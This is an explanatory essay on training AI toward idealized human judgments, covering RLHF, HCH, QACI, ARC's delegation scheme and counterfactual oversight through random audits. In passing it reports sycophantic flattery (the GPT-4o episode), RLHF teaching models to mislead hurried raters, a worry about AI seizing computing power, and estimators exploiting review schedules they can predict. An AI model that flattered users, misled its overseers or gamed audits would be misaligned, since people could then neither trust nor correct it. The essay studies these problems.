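# Training AI toward human judgments that are defined but never made

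## Why anyone would train toward a judgment nobody will make

An idealized judgment is the verdict a specified judge would reach after a specified deliberation that nobody carries out. The judge may be one person or a committee, and the deliberation may run for centuries or require more helpers than exist. Several proposals in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want, use such a verdict to define correct behaviour and involve training a model to aim at it. The reasons concern how developers now train models on human opinion and how reliable that opinion is when people give it in a hurry.

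### Reward models and quick ratings

Some tasks can be checked automatically, as when a program is run against its tests, but most requests to a chatbot can't. For tasks without an automatic check, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) names two dominant sources of training signal: comparisons between answers, and scores against a written checklist, or rubric. The usual method for learning from comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that nobody can write down a formula for what people value in an answer, but people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

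Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that outputs a number r for any prompt and answer, so that the numbers reproduce the raters' picks as closely as possible. In the widely used Bradley–Terry version, the probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ on prompt x is

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

Equal scores mean a predicted 50% chance that a rater prefers the first answer to the second, and a two-point lead raises that to about 88%. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. The reward model scores these answers in the rater's place, most of them are never read by a person, and training rewards the raters' habits as well as their good sense.

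Some of the habits are well known. Lambert lists a preference for long answers, for certain formatting, and for agreement with what the user already believes. Lack of time makes matters worse. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that a rater who has all the information but no time to use it is in effect missing part of it.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how training can amplify a model's small tendency to agree with users' false beliefs. It proves that optimization makes a trait more common exactly when, among the answers the original model would give, the trait has a positive covariance with an exponential function of the reward. So if agreeing answers are over-represented near the top of the scores, training produces more of them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia then took factual questions in which the user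 voices a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they sampled several replies and kept the best-scoring one, agreement rose with the number of samples on those prompts and fell on the remaining majority.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added, among other changes, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users in a small trial seemed to like the updated model. Some expert testers, whose job was to spend a lot of time with each new model, reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' response and released the update. It then found that the model was flattering people and validating their doubts and anger,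 and began withdrawing the update within days. Its early assessment was that the click data had probably contributed by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

A much-cited experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer about a long passage, and found that RLHF raised approval without raising correctness. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a re-examination in ICLR Blogposts, found that the training code had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, and that the reward model never received the passage. The re-examiners fixed these faults, switched to a newer base model and reran one setting, where training raised accuracy from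 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

A slower procedure doesn't always beat a faster one, either. Yang and colleagues had practising lawyers assess AI-written legal work deliberately produced at three levels of quality. Simple comparisons recovered the intended order far better than rubric scores did (average rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150) and took less than half the time. But the lawyers using rubrics spent the extra time applying a checklist someone else had written, so the result has little bearing on what they would have concluded after a week with the same documents.

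### Aiming at the slower verdict

Evans argues in *Predicting Slow Judgment* that a system should take the action that would get the highest approval after slow judgment, for example after five days of thinking. Slow judgment includes research, experiments and talking to experts. Quick signals correlate with slow judgments, so a system that optimizes quick signals may do well at first, but Evans expects the two to diverge eventually. The technical report that followed, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018), gives the example of a student looking for video lectures who gets recommendations based on clicks and likes. The student would prefer the opinion of someone who spent five hours tracking down the lecturer's sources, because a lecture can seem useful at first glance and be full of errors.

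Designers of recommender systems ran into this problem early. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) recount in *What are you optimizing for?* how systems that maximized clicks filled up with clickbait, after which companies moved to other measures, such as time spent on the page, and then to classifiers trained on human labels. They suggest showing users a summary of the past month's recommendations, giving them time to reflect, and asking how well the recommendations match their goals. They also cite arguments from political philosophy and bioethics that informed, deliberate evaluations are better than immediate ones.

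Extra time changes what people conclude. In a pilot study that Evans reports, people estimated quantities or judged politicians' statements under successively longer time limits. Between the shortest and longest limits, accuracy rose from 59% to 79% on the estimates and from 56% to 65% on the political statements. On the political statements, 12% of answers crossed the 50% mark at the first extension of time, and 5% did at the last, which ended at nine minutes. People also grew more confident, and on the political statements their confidence tended to rise more than their accuracy.

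A developer could occasionally pay for five days of thought about an answer, but could never pay for an idealized judgment. Part of the motive for training toward one is that every review a developer can afford has a limit, and a model under strong optimization pressure may end up producing work whose flaws are just beyond what the review can catch. Lengthening a hypothetical review from forty hours to forty thousand costs nothing, since nobody runs it. The researcher Paul Christiano wrote down a formal target of this kind in 2012 and later proposed another, HCH, in which a person answers questions with help from copies of themselves, who have the same help. The obvious objection is that nobody can look up a verdict that nobody reaches, and much of the difficulty with these proposals follows from that.

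### Two drafts of a transplant rule

Suppose a hospital has too few kidneys for its patients and uses an AI system to write the rule for allocating them. The system produces two drafts. Draft A is one page long and ranks patients by the years of life a transplant should add. Draft B is eleven pages long and weighs those years against time on the waiting list and the chance that the patient's immune system rejects the organ. To train the system, a judge has to compare the drafts and give, as a percentage, their confidence that Draft B is better.

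A rater with one minute likes the short, clear draft and says 20%. A panel of surgeons, a statistician and patients' representatives then spends 40 hours on the question. They test both draft rules on past records, find that Draft A passes over almost all older patients, and say 75%. Given a thousand years and every record and expert it asked for, the same panel might find that Draft B's credit for waiting time mostly helps patients whose doctors put them on the list early, and settle on 35%. That last figure is assumed for the example, since nobody could supply it in a real case.

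The example is simplified, since in the United States a national network designs the allocation policy (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*). But the shifting verdicts are realistic. When the same paper's researchers interviewed 20 members of the public about who should receive a kidney, four changed their opinions during the conversation, and six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their decisions. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) presented the same pairs of patients to more than 400 people several times over up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to the same case 6–20% of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs.

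A later answer isn't necessarily wiser. In the larger study, some people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, and others seemed to vary at random, perhaps because they were tired or inattentive. Anyone who specifies a long deliberation therefore has to say which changes count as progress and rule out those caused by boredom.

### Three errors, one of them measurable

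The 40-hour verdict is the affordable judgment, which is the verdict of the longest or best-supported deliberation that people can run on at least some cases. The panel's imagined thousand-year verdict is the idealized judgment. Training needs a number for every draft the system writes, including the thousands that no panel will ever review. The estimator, a trained model that outputs a guess at the idealized judgment, supplies that number, as the reward model does in RLHF. Wen and colleagues use a similar scheme, with untimed experts at the top, hurried raters below them and the reward model at the bottom, but in their scheme people do make the top-level judgment.

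Suppose the estimator outputs 74% for the two drafts, but the hospital's instructions told the panel to consider only the hospital's own patients, even though other hospitals draw on the same supply of organs. Suppose also that with better instructions, the thousand-year verdict would have been 30%. More time does not fix this kind of error, because the panel would spend all thousand years considering only the hospital's own patients.

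| Error | What it compares | In the example | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Estimator's output and affordable judgment | 74 − 75 = −1 | Yes, on a sample of cases that get the 40-hour review |
| Extrapolation gap | Affordable judgment and idealized judgment | 75 − 35 = 40 | Never directly |
| Specification error | Idealized judgment as written down and what its authors should have wanted | 35 − 30 = 5 | No, though people can read the specification and argue about it |

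The three add up to −1 + 40 + 5 = 44 points, the full distance between the estimator's output and the right answer. The hospital can observe only the first, the prediction error of −1. If it reviewed 200 randomly chosen pairs of drafts and found that the estimator missed the panel's verdict by one point on average, those figures would be the same whether the thousand-year verdicts agreed with the panel or contradicted it on every pair. More reviews of the same length would measure the prediction error more precisely but leave the other 45 points unchanged.

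Training can widen the gap. If Draft B's flaw is one that a 40-hour panel tends to miss, an accurate estimator of the panel's verdict may give high scores to drafts with that flaw. Optimization makes a trait more common when it is over-represented among high-scoring outputs, according to the covariance result of Shapira and colleagues. The system would then write rules with the flaw more often than they appeared in the original sample, and the panel would keep approving them.

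Even the measurable error may not come entirely from the model. Evans and colleagues measured it as the average squared difference between a model's predictions and slow human judgments held back from training. If a second panel would have said 65% where the first said 75%, part of this difference is disagreement between panels, which no estimator can remove.

Whether an idealized judgment is a usable target depends partly on how an estimator can approximate something that never appears in its training data. One approach, counterfactual oversight, consults a real overseer on a small random sample of cases and predicts the overseer's verdict on the rest. Other approaches try to assemble the long deliberation from short pieces. Another problem is finding errors, especially those that a sample of 40-hour reviews cannot reveal. One proposal, debate, has two models argue for opposing answers before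 a weaker judge. It is also unclear whether an unobservable target helps or hurts verification. An AI system cannot bribe a panel or alter a record to change a verdict that was never given, but the hospital also cannot check the estimator's answer against that verdict.

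## Writing down the hypothetical deliberation

The hospital could write "aim at what the panel would say after a thousand years" in one line, but that would leave nearly all of the deliberation unspecified. Someone has to decide how the surgeons could deliberate for that long, whether by not ageing, training successors or existing as computer simulations. Someone also has to decide which records they may see, whether they can run trials or consult outsiders, and how to get one percentage from them if they still disagree at the end. Any of these choices could change the verdict, and a badly chosen rule could mislead the panel without anyone seeing it happen, because the deliberation will never be run.

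The general strategy is called indirect normativity. *Indirect normativity*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as defining an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions, instead of writing them down directly.

One early decision is what the imagined judge judges. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay from Christiano's blog, gives two versions:

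U(w) = the score that the judge would give the world w once an idealized reflection was over

U′(a) = the score that the judge would give the action a once the same reflection was over

An AI that uses U has to estimate the expected value of U(w) if it takes action a. That requires a probability distribution over possible worlds and a theory of what "if it takes action a" means, which decision theorists dispute. With U′, the imagined judge works out both during the reflection. Christiano adds that U′ may be easier to define, because a whole world is enormous and people might have to change a great deal before they could evaluate one. The judge needs to foresee an action's consequences only about as well as the AI can, since consequences the AI can't anticipate won't affect its choice. Christiano leaves open whether a very capable AI could be organized around U′. The kidney panel, which compares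 two drafts of a rule, is closer to U′.

### A simulated person with a powerful computer

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) proposes a precise goal for an AI. To Christiano's knowledge, it was the first such goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats, though he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. The goal is to maximize the number that a hypothetical deliberator would output after thinking for as long as it likes. The deliberator is an emulation, a simulation of one particular person's brain, in an environment with powerful resources, and it can build other minds to help. The number can depend on what the AI does because a simulated person with enough computing power could work out what is happening in the outside world and score it.

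The definition amounts to a piece of code that would produce the number if someone ran it for an extremely long time. Early readers asked how an AI could pursue a goal it could never compute. The reply was that the AI only has to reason about the likely output, as the people discussing the proposal were already doing. But if reasoning is a poor substitute for running the code, the AI might have a motive to seize as much computing power as it could. Another worry was that the deliberator has to be competent enough to use the time well. An incompetent one may make no progress even in a million years, and nobody knows how much competence is enough.

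One critic found it superficial to hand the problem to imaginary people on imaginary hardware when the researchers could try to solve it themselves. Christiano replied that when a catastrophe threatens, it makes sense to concentrate on avoiding death and leave the philosophy to someone with more time. He also valued the proposal's precision because critics can object to specific parts of it.

### Copies of one person, and what they would cost

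HCH, which Christiano described in January 2016, uses many copies of a person in place of one long life. The person, Hugh, has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if Hugh had the machine. Christiano called this the best way he had to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he granted that it had plenty of problems. He also defined versions that a trained model could carry out, which are distinct from HCH itself. The definition of HCH doesn't specify who Hugh is or how long each copy has to think.

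Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* sets the time at 15 minutes. Ought was a research organization that studied whether people could solve hard problems by splitting them up. In the paper's example, the first worker is asked for 351 × 5019 and can ask for 300 × 5019 and 51 × 5019. Two other workers answer 1,505,700 and 255,969, and the first worker adds these to get 1,761,669. Each worker sees only their own question, the subquestions they have asked and the replies. To keep the process finite, the first worker starts with a budget of calls and gives part of it to each subquestion, and any unused calls are returned with the answer. HCH is the limiting case in which the number of calls is unlimited.

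For the kidney drafts, the person at the top might ask how many years of life each draft would add, how often each would pass over older patients, and who gains from credit for waiting time. Suppose everyone asks three subquestions and the tree goes ten levels below the top. The number of judgments is

1 + 3 + 3² + … + 3¹⁰ = (3¹¹ − 1) / 2 = 88,573

At 15 minutes each, that comes to about 22,000 hours, or roughly 11 working years, for one verdict on one pair of drafts. Two-thirds of the judgments (59,049) are at the bottom level, where people answer without help. One more level would take the total to 265,720 judgments and about 33 working years. A very rich developer could pay for the ten-level tree once or twice, so the judgment would be affordable in only a handful of cases.

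The definition assumes that answers arrive instantly, but real workers have to wait for them. If the clock stops while a worker waits, they get extra time to think. Ought prefers to pass the worker's notes to a fresh worker when a reply comes in, which loses anything the first worker was thinking but hadn't written down.

Plain HCH also has trouble with large inputs, since every message must be short enough for a person to read in the time allowed. Nobody can read a million transplant records in 15 minutes. Ought addresses this by letting workers pass pointers, which are labels that stand for a piece of data and that the next worker may open or hand on. In plain HCH, a copy no longer exists after it gives its answer. Strong HCH lets a worker keep a pointer to a copy, return to it with a follow-up question, or give the pointer to someone else.

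The choice of Hugh matters less if Hugh has strict instructions. One discussion of HCH's safety compared an ordinary hired worker with a worker who follows a safety team's manual on how to split up questions. It also covered the case where the team writes out the right subquestions for 100 million possible queries, so that no worker is needed. In that case the team does the deliberating, and the quality of the verdict depends on whether the team foresaw every important mistake. A worker with a manual can still notice a typo in a question and answer sensibly. But the more the worker relies on the manual, the more the proposal depends on experts solving the hard problems of reasoning in advance, and part of HCH's appeal was that it seemed to avoid this.

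### Delegating one day at a time

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed a different definition in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. The report is mainly about how to train a model to tell people information that its predictions don't show. For example, a model that predicts what a security camera will show may contain the information that someone has tampered with the camera, even though the predicted picture looks fine. ARC then considered what a developer could do with an AI that truthfully answered any clear question a person could understand. Asking it "how good is the far future if you do this?" wouldn't work, because the answer might depend on ideas that nobody has yet.

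The definition therefore starts with judgments a person can already make. They can say what they would like to happen to them over the next 24 hours, and they can look at the people the AI's actions might lead to and say whom they would trust to decide next. By default this is a slightly later version of themselves, but it could be someone wiser. That person chooses the next delegate in the same way, and so on through many steps. Eventually the delegates understand enough to have opinions about the far future. Those opinions are, by definition, the first person's values on matters the first person doesn't yet understand.

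Christiano, who worked on both definitions, later explained the change. He was mainly concerned that an AI might be able to acquire power without being able to reason about the abstract code in the 2012 version. The new definition relies on predictions about how people behave and where the AI's own plans lead, which such an AI should find easy to make. A smaller concern was that the 2012 deliberators live in conditions unlike anyone's real life, so they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. In the new version they live in the real world under the AI's protection, and ideally can't tell that they are part of a definition. He also wanted to find out what kinds of answers a method for eliciting latent knowledge would have to deliver.

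A questioner pointed out that a chain of delegation could lead to people in very improbable futures, whom the AI would have no reason to predict well. Christiano replied that he had in mind people very similar to those who would actually exist. The questioner also asked how anyone could get advice about today from a future person absorbed in their own life. On Christiano's account, each delegate says only what they want for their own future. The AI infers that an earlier choice was poor if that choice leaves the AI unable to provide what the later people want.

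Christiano conceded that the strongest form of this probably fails. A delegate might grow wiser and see that something in their past was a mistake, but if they report it, the AI would steer toward a different past and that delegate would never exist. A delegate who cares about their own life therefore has a reason to keep quiet. Christiano said it wasn't clear how to handle this.

### One real day and many imagined ones

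Tamsin Leake's proposal, question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), starts from an event that does take place. The AI generates a large file of random text and sends it to its user. The user thinks about it for a day and sends back a file in reply, and the AI does nothing else until then. The AI's goal depends on what the user would have replied if the first file had contained something different.

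One imagined file might contain a request for a mathematical function that represents human values. The user's imagined reply goes into another imagined file, with a request to improve it, and the chain continues until a reply begins with an agreed phrase that means the work is done. The AI takes the formula after that phrase as its goal. Each imagined user has one day and starts with no memory of the others, so users can pass on what they learn only through the file. The file has no size limit and can contain software, so later users could receive tools as well as notes. Leake also suggested longer intervals, several users, and branching networks of queries instead of a single chain.

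Leake and Persson wrote the scheme out as mathematics in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal* and considered most of the critical details settled. In *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, the imagined user also chooses the decision theory, much as the judge does under U′.

Ought describes a series of workers who each spend 15 minutes on the same problem and leave notes for the next. The QACI chain has the same structure, and a chain of 365,000 one-day steps would give the kidney panel its thousand years.

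| Proposal | Who deliberates | Time | Help | How to read off the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 formalization | A simulation of one person | As long as it takes | Powerful computing, and any minds it builds | A number that the AI tries to raise |
| HCH | Copies of one person | Short for each copy, with no limit on copies | Written answers from further copies | The top copy's answer |
| Finite HCH | The same | About 22,000 hours in the example | The same, down to a set depth | The top copy's answer |
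| ARC's 2021 definition | A real person, then a chain of delegates | Many short steps | Whatever their world contains, with the AI's protection | What later delegates want for their own futures |
| QACI | The user, on one particular day | One day per query | A file from the previous query | The formula after an agreed phrase |

### Whether the recursion has an answer

HCH refers to itself, so its definition works like an equation. Let f(q) be the machine's answer to question q, and let H(q, f) be what Hugh says when asked q with that machine at hand. HCH is any f for which

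f(q) = H(q, f) for every question q

An equation of this form has exactly one solution if Hugh asks only questions simpler than the one he received, and questions can't keep getting simpler forever. He answers the simplest questions unaided, those answers determine the answers to the next simplest, and so on up to the original question. The multiplication example works this way.

With other versions of Hugh, the equation may have many solutions or none. Suppose Hugh always puts the same question to the machine and repeats what it says. The equation becomes f(q) = f(q), and every possible set of answers satisfies it. Or suppose Hugh is contrary, and answers a yes-or-no question by asking the machine and saying the opposite. Then no fixed answer satisfies the equation. If answers can be random, saying yes half the time is a solution for the contrary Hugh. More generally, if there are finitely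 many questions and answers, Hugh asks a limited number of questions, and each consultation draws a fresh answer, then Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one solution in probabilities, but not a unique one.

The extra solutions could be bad. One reader of Christiano's proposal imagined a "universal answer", a text that leads anyone who reads it to repeat it. If every copy returns that text, the equation holds. Christiano agreed that the definition picks out a class of solutions when questions can loop back on themselves. He said that anyone who uses it has to rule out the bad ones and should not count on a method happening to find the good one.

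Stopping at a fixed depth avoids these problems. Let f₀ be Hugh's unaided answer, and let each further level consult the one below, so that fₙ(q) = H(q, fₙ₋₁). Each question then has exactly one answer at each depth, as long as Hugh's own responses are well defined. But the answer may depend on the depth. If the contrary Hugh says yes unaided, he says no with one level below him, yes with two, and keeps alternating as levels are added. The Hugh who repeats the machine's answer gives his unaided answer at every depth, so the extra levels don't improve it.

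Hugh might instead average his own estimate of 40% with the machine's answer to the same question. A consistent answer p must then satisfy p = 20 + 0.5p, and the only solution is p = 40. If the answer at the bottom level is 80%, the answers at the levels above it are 60%, 50%, 45% and so on, and after ten levels the answer is within a twentieth of a point of 40%. A ten-level tree therefore approximates an infinite one well, and the starting figure hardly matters.

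A specifier can also forbid loops directly. Ought's budget does this if it counts as part of the question, because each subquestion then has fewer remaining calls than the question above it. Hugh can also keep a record of the questions that led to his own and refuse to ask any of them again. It also helps if "I couldn't make progress on this" is an acceptable reply. These rules give HCH a definite answer, but they don't improve the quality of that answer.

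### Whether there is a fact about what people would say

Even if the panel's procedure is finite, there may be no definite answer to what the panel would have said if it had carried the procedure out. The philosopher W. V. Quine gave an example of this problem when he asked what would have been true if Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian, had been compatriots. Both might have been French or both Italian, and nothing about the actual world seems to settle which. Two philosophical accounts of such statements both allow for this. David Lewis held that a statement of this kind is true only if the outcome holds in all the possible worlds most similar to ours, so neither "they would have been French" nor "they would have been Italian" is true. Robert Stalnaker held that one world is the closest but that it may be indeterminate which.

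The verdict of a thousand-year panel is even less determinate than the answer in the Bizet and Verdi case, since there are so many ways to keep a committee going for that long. The 2012 formalization addresses this by using a program with fixed inputs and no random element, which has a definite output even if nobody ever runs it, just as a very distant digit of pi has a definite value. The specifier must still say what happens if the program never stops and choose the details of the simulation. A different room, brain scan or random seed might have led to another verdict, so the output is determinate but partly arbitrary.

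In QACI, the user is a real person on a real day and only the contents of one file are changed, so there is less to imagine than with a thousand-year panel. But small accidents during the day could still alter a reply, and these effects could add up over a long chain of replies.

A specification can also accept a spread of outcomes and define the idealized judgment as their average. Suppose half the ways of continuing the panel's work end at 10% and half at 60%. The average is 35%, the figure in the kidney example, though no version of the panel says 35%. An estimator that outputs only the average would hide that the panel's conclusion depends on luck, so a careful specification would also require the spread.

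The order of arguments can matter as much as luck. Suppose a panel starts at 50% confidence in Draft B and stops once its confidence rises above 80% or falls below 20%. One argument moves it 35 points toward B, and another moves it 35 points toward A. If the panel hears the argument for B first, it stops at 85%; if it hears the argument for A first, it stops at 15%. Making the panel hear everything before it stops would remove this effect. But order could still matter if the first argument changed how the members understood the second, which is common in real discussions. A specifier could call for many panels that hear the arguments in random orders, and accept a verdict only where most of them agree. The remaining cases would then have no verdict.

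The people around the deliberator may also affect the outcome. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* liked the 2012 formalization for taking few sides in moral philosophy, but doubted that people's basic norms determine their moral views. Those views seem to depend heavily on social surroundings, including contests for status. Some of these contests also give people a reason to stop revising their views and resist further reflection. If so, a transplant surgeon in an isolated simulation and the same surgeon among colleagues might settle on different rules, and the specifier would have to decide which rules count.

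### Why defer to an ideal adviser at all

Philosophers have worked on a similar problem for decades. Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person would want their actual self to want. David Sobel objected that nobody could gather the information fairly. To compare two lives properly, the informed version might have to know what it is like to live each one, but living the first changes how the second feels. Erasing their memory between the two lives removes that effect but leaves them unable to compare the experiences. HCH resembles the version with the erased memory, since each copy starts fresh and the person at the top has to rely on the copies' written reports.

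In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) discusses the broader view that people should value whatever an idealized version of them would value. He had been inclined to accept this view, but saw problems of circularity, indeterminacy and passivity. The circularity arises when someone asks which idealization is the right one. If the hospital lets the thousand-year panel choose its own rules of deliberation, it must still give the panel some starting rules, and different starting rules might have led the panel to endorse different ones. If the hospital chooses the rules itself, the verdict depends partly on the ordinary, hurried judgment that the exercise was supposed to improve on.

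Christiano's approach lets reflection run until it has probably converged. That helps if most reasonable starting points lead to the same conclusion. If they lead to several stable conclusions, more time only makes the people who reach each one more confident in it.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith concludes that idealization can't supply a privileged standard of value unless certain strong empirical assumptions hold. He still accepts that people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and that they can choose how much authority to give to the outputs of various processes or the attitudes of various imagined beings. That may be enough for training. The hospital needs a target that improves on one-minute ratings, and it can have good reasons to think that a panel with full records and plenty of time would provide one, even if the thousand-year panel doesn't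 define the true worth of a kidney rule. But the hospital is still responsible for choosing the target, and a poor choice causes specification error even if the estimator predicts the panel's judgment accurately.

The passivity problem concerns what happens to people who keep deferring. Carlsmith argues that a person can't forever try to approximate the self they would become, because they also have to make themselves into someone, often here and now. A similar concern appears in *how is arc planning to use elk*, a discussion of ARC's 2021 definition. One participant wanted people to decide when and how AI enters into their moral deliberation, without pressure to deploy a system quickly. Every proposal this participant had seen for replacing that deliberation with AI seemed really bad to them. An idealized judgment about which kidney draft is better leaves most of this deliberation to people,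 whereas a single formula for human values, such as the QACI chain is meant to produce, would replace much of it.

### One long thought or a very large office

Many people explain HCH as a way to get the benefits of one person thinking for a very long time. The comparison goes back to Christiano's first description of the idea as a person's "considered judgment", which they reach after a few days with access to an oracle that gives their considered judgment on other questions.

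House-hunting is a good case for comparing one person who has unlimited time with many copies of that person. A buyer might be open to hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, each with dozens of features to check. With unlimited time, the buyer could go through them all alone. With enough copies, one could check a neighbourhood's safety, another its prices, and a third could combine their reports into an overall view. Others could compare neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left. The result should be much the same, because the job can be split into tasks that can be done separately.

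Critics reply that HCH is more like an infinite bureaucracy, in which nobody thinks for long even if the total hours add up to centuries. In the ten-level tree, if everyone sends out all three subquestions at once, the longest chain of thought from bottom to top is eleven people at 15 minutes each, or 2 hours and 45 minutes. One person working alone for 22,000 hours would have a chain thousands of times longer. Workers can lengthen the chain by waiting for one answer before asking the next question, but they still have to pass on their thinking in messages that someone can read and use within 15 minutes. Such messages may not convey a half-formed hunch or the familiarity that comes from working with the same records for months.

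The dispute is about whether hard problems can be split into pieces this small. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* questions whether they can when each copy runs for at most one day. Christiano once guessed what a tree of such copies could do if it had ten levels and each person had a day and ten subquestions, which comes to about 1.1 billion days of work. He thought it might get roughly from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, provided the copies could pass pointers, but he added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The person who had asked was doubtful, because a day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus. A copy that never learns calculus would have to manage others who don't know it either.

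Defenders of HCH have since weakened the claim. Several of them treat the long-thinking person as an aid to intuition, and say that safety requires only that a large team of copies of a non-expert could match an expert. In one of their examples, a business owner can't draft a good contract, and they hope that 2¹⁰⁰ copies of the owner could do as well as an owner who had studied law for a year. They also point out that "a person thinking for 10,000 years" is no clearer than HCH, because nobody knows what such a person would be like. People who use the phrase also assume, without saying so, that the person would keep their original values.

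Large trees are also vulnerable to mistakes in a way that one careful thinker may not be. Ought notes that an error at the top ruins the answer and that an uncaught error lower down can spread upward. If each of the 88,573 judgments independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake, the tree would contain about nine such mistakes on average, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 7,000. Copies of the same person may also share blind spots, in which case their errors won't be independent and asking more copies won't expose them.

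Strong HCH narrows the difference between the office and the single thinker, because a copy that someone can consult repeatedly can build up an understanding over time. One critic pointed out that if the person at the top can keep returning to one very capable copy, they have little reason to split the question, and the scheme turns into one agent thinking for a long time while a weaker one asks it questions. That might work, but it would give up the small, separate steps that were supposed to make HCH's reasoning easy to trust.

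## Labelling a random sample and predicting the rest

HCH and the other specifications define a verdict, but they don't give a developer any training labels. Counterfactual oversight, which Christiano also proposed, gets them from a deliberation that people can afford to run now and then. In the kidney example, the overseer is the 40-hour panel, and every pair of drafts goes through the same steps:

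1. The estimator predicts what the panel would say if the hospital consulted it.
2. The hospital uses the prediction to train the drafting system, as if it were the panel's verdict.
3. A biased coin decides whether the panel reviews the pair. The estimator can't predict how the coin will land.
4. On heads, the panel deliberates and its verdict becomes a training label for the estimator. On tails, nobody looks at the pair.

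The hospital can act on the prediction without waiting for the panel, whose verdict can arrive weeks later. This makes very slow overseers practical, whereas a person who has to approve each action before it happens has to be quick. Christiano suggests that even a democracy could be the overseer.

Christiano gives two reasons for not lowering the chance of a review to zero. An overseer who steps in once a century may forget how to do the job, though one person could stay in practice by reviewing a few decisions a day from thousands of machines. The model also needs examples to learn from, and how many depends on what it already knows about people. For example, a person asked to be careful with some boxes can guess how the speaker would feel about dropping them.

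### Why the reviewed cases resemble the rest

Developers often train a model on labels collected in advance. The model may then be used on cases unlike the training data, or may have learned a pattern that held only in that data. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, another of Christiano's posts, says the usual remedies are to keep collecting labels while the system is running and to make the training data as similar as possible to the cases the system will handle. Counterfactual oversight does both as fully as possible, because any case the system handles may become a training example.

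The guarantee follows from a short calculation. Let p be the estimator's prediction for a case, y the verdict the panel would give if it reviewed the case, and e = (p − y)² the squared error. Let C = 1 if the coin selects the case, which happens with probability q, and C = 0 otherwise. If the coin is independent of the case, the prediction and the panel's would-be verdict, then

E[e | C = 1] = E[e | C = 0] = E[e]

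The expected error is therefore the same on reviewed and unreviewed cases. So is the expected value of anything else about them, such as draft length. It also follows that E[C × e / q] = E[e], so the hospital can add up the errors it sees and divide by q to get an unbiased estimate of the total error on all cases, reviewed or not.

This method depends on the estimator being unable to predict which pairs will be reviewed. If the hospital always chose pairs on Mondays, or prepared fuller files for the pairs it meant to review, an estimator could be accurate on those pairs and inaccurate on the rest, and the sample wouldn't reveal the difference. Christiano thinks a cryptographic random number generator would be overkill for ordinary systems, but finds it useful to know that a nearly foolproof version exists and needs few resources.

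The hospital also has to keep sampling and retraining, because by June the drafting system may be producing kinds of rules that weren't in the March sample. If the hospital is still selecting drafts at random, the new kinds will enter the sample in proportion to how common they are, and the estimator can learn from them.

Continued learning can limit the total number of mistakes. Suppose there are a million candidate rules for predicting whether the panel will prefer Draft B, and one of them is always right. The estimator follows the majority of the rules that no review has contradicted. Each mistake that a review finds eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so reviews can find at most 19 mistakes, however long the system runs. If the hospital reviews one case in 100, the expected number of mistakes across all cases is at most 100 times 19, or 1,900. If it reviews one in 100,000,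 the limit is 1.9 million.

In *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano defines an online guarantee as a guarantee that, on any sequence of cases, the predictor does almost as well in total as the best fixed predictor in some comparison class. A batch guarantee covers only new cases from the same distribution as the training cases, so it is hard to rely on after release. Proofs of online guarantees rarely extend to large neural networks, though Christiano expects such networks to behave similarly in practice.

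This method doesn't work for the thousand-year verdict, because no pair can be randomly selected for a review that nobody ever runs. Christiano raises the same difficulty for a model that learns from questions people can answer and must then answer ones they can't. Many different models fit the same training answers, including one that has learned what people would say instead of what is true. He adds that "if you can test something, you can train it", at least a bit, so a developer who can't produce labels that distinguish these models can't check the model's behaviour on those questions either.

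### How much a hundred reviews can show

Christiano's illustrative rate of review is 0.001%, or one decision in 100,000. At that rate, ten million decisions would lead to about 100 reviews. At 40 hours each, the reviews would take the hospital's panel 4,000 hours, or about two working years.

Suppose the panel disagrees with none of the 100 predictions. If the true error rate is r, the chance of seeing no disagreements is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 3%. So at 95% confidence, the hospital can't rule out an error rate of up to about 3%, or 300,000 wrong decisions out of ten million. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 reviews with no disagreements, which would take the panel 60 working years.

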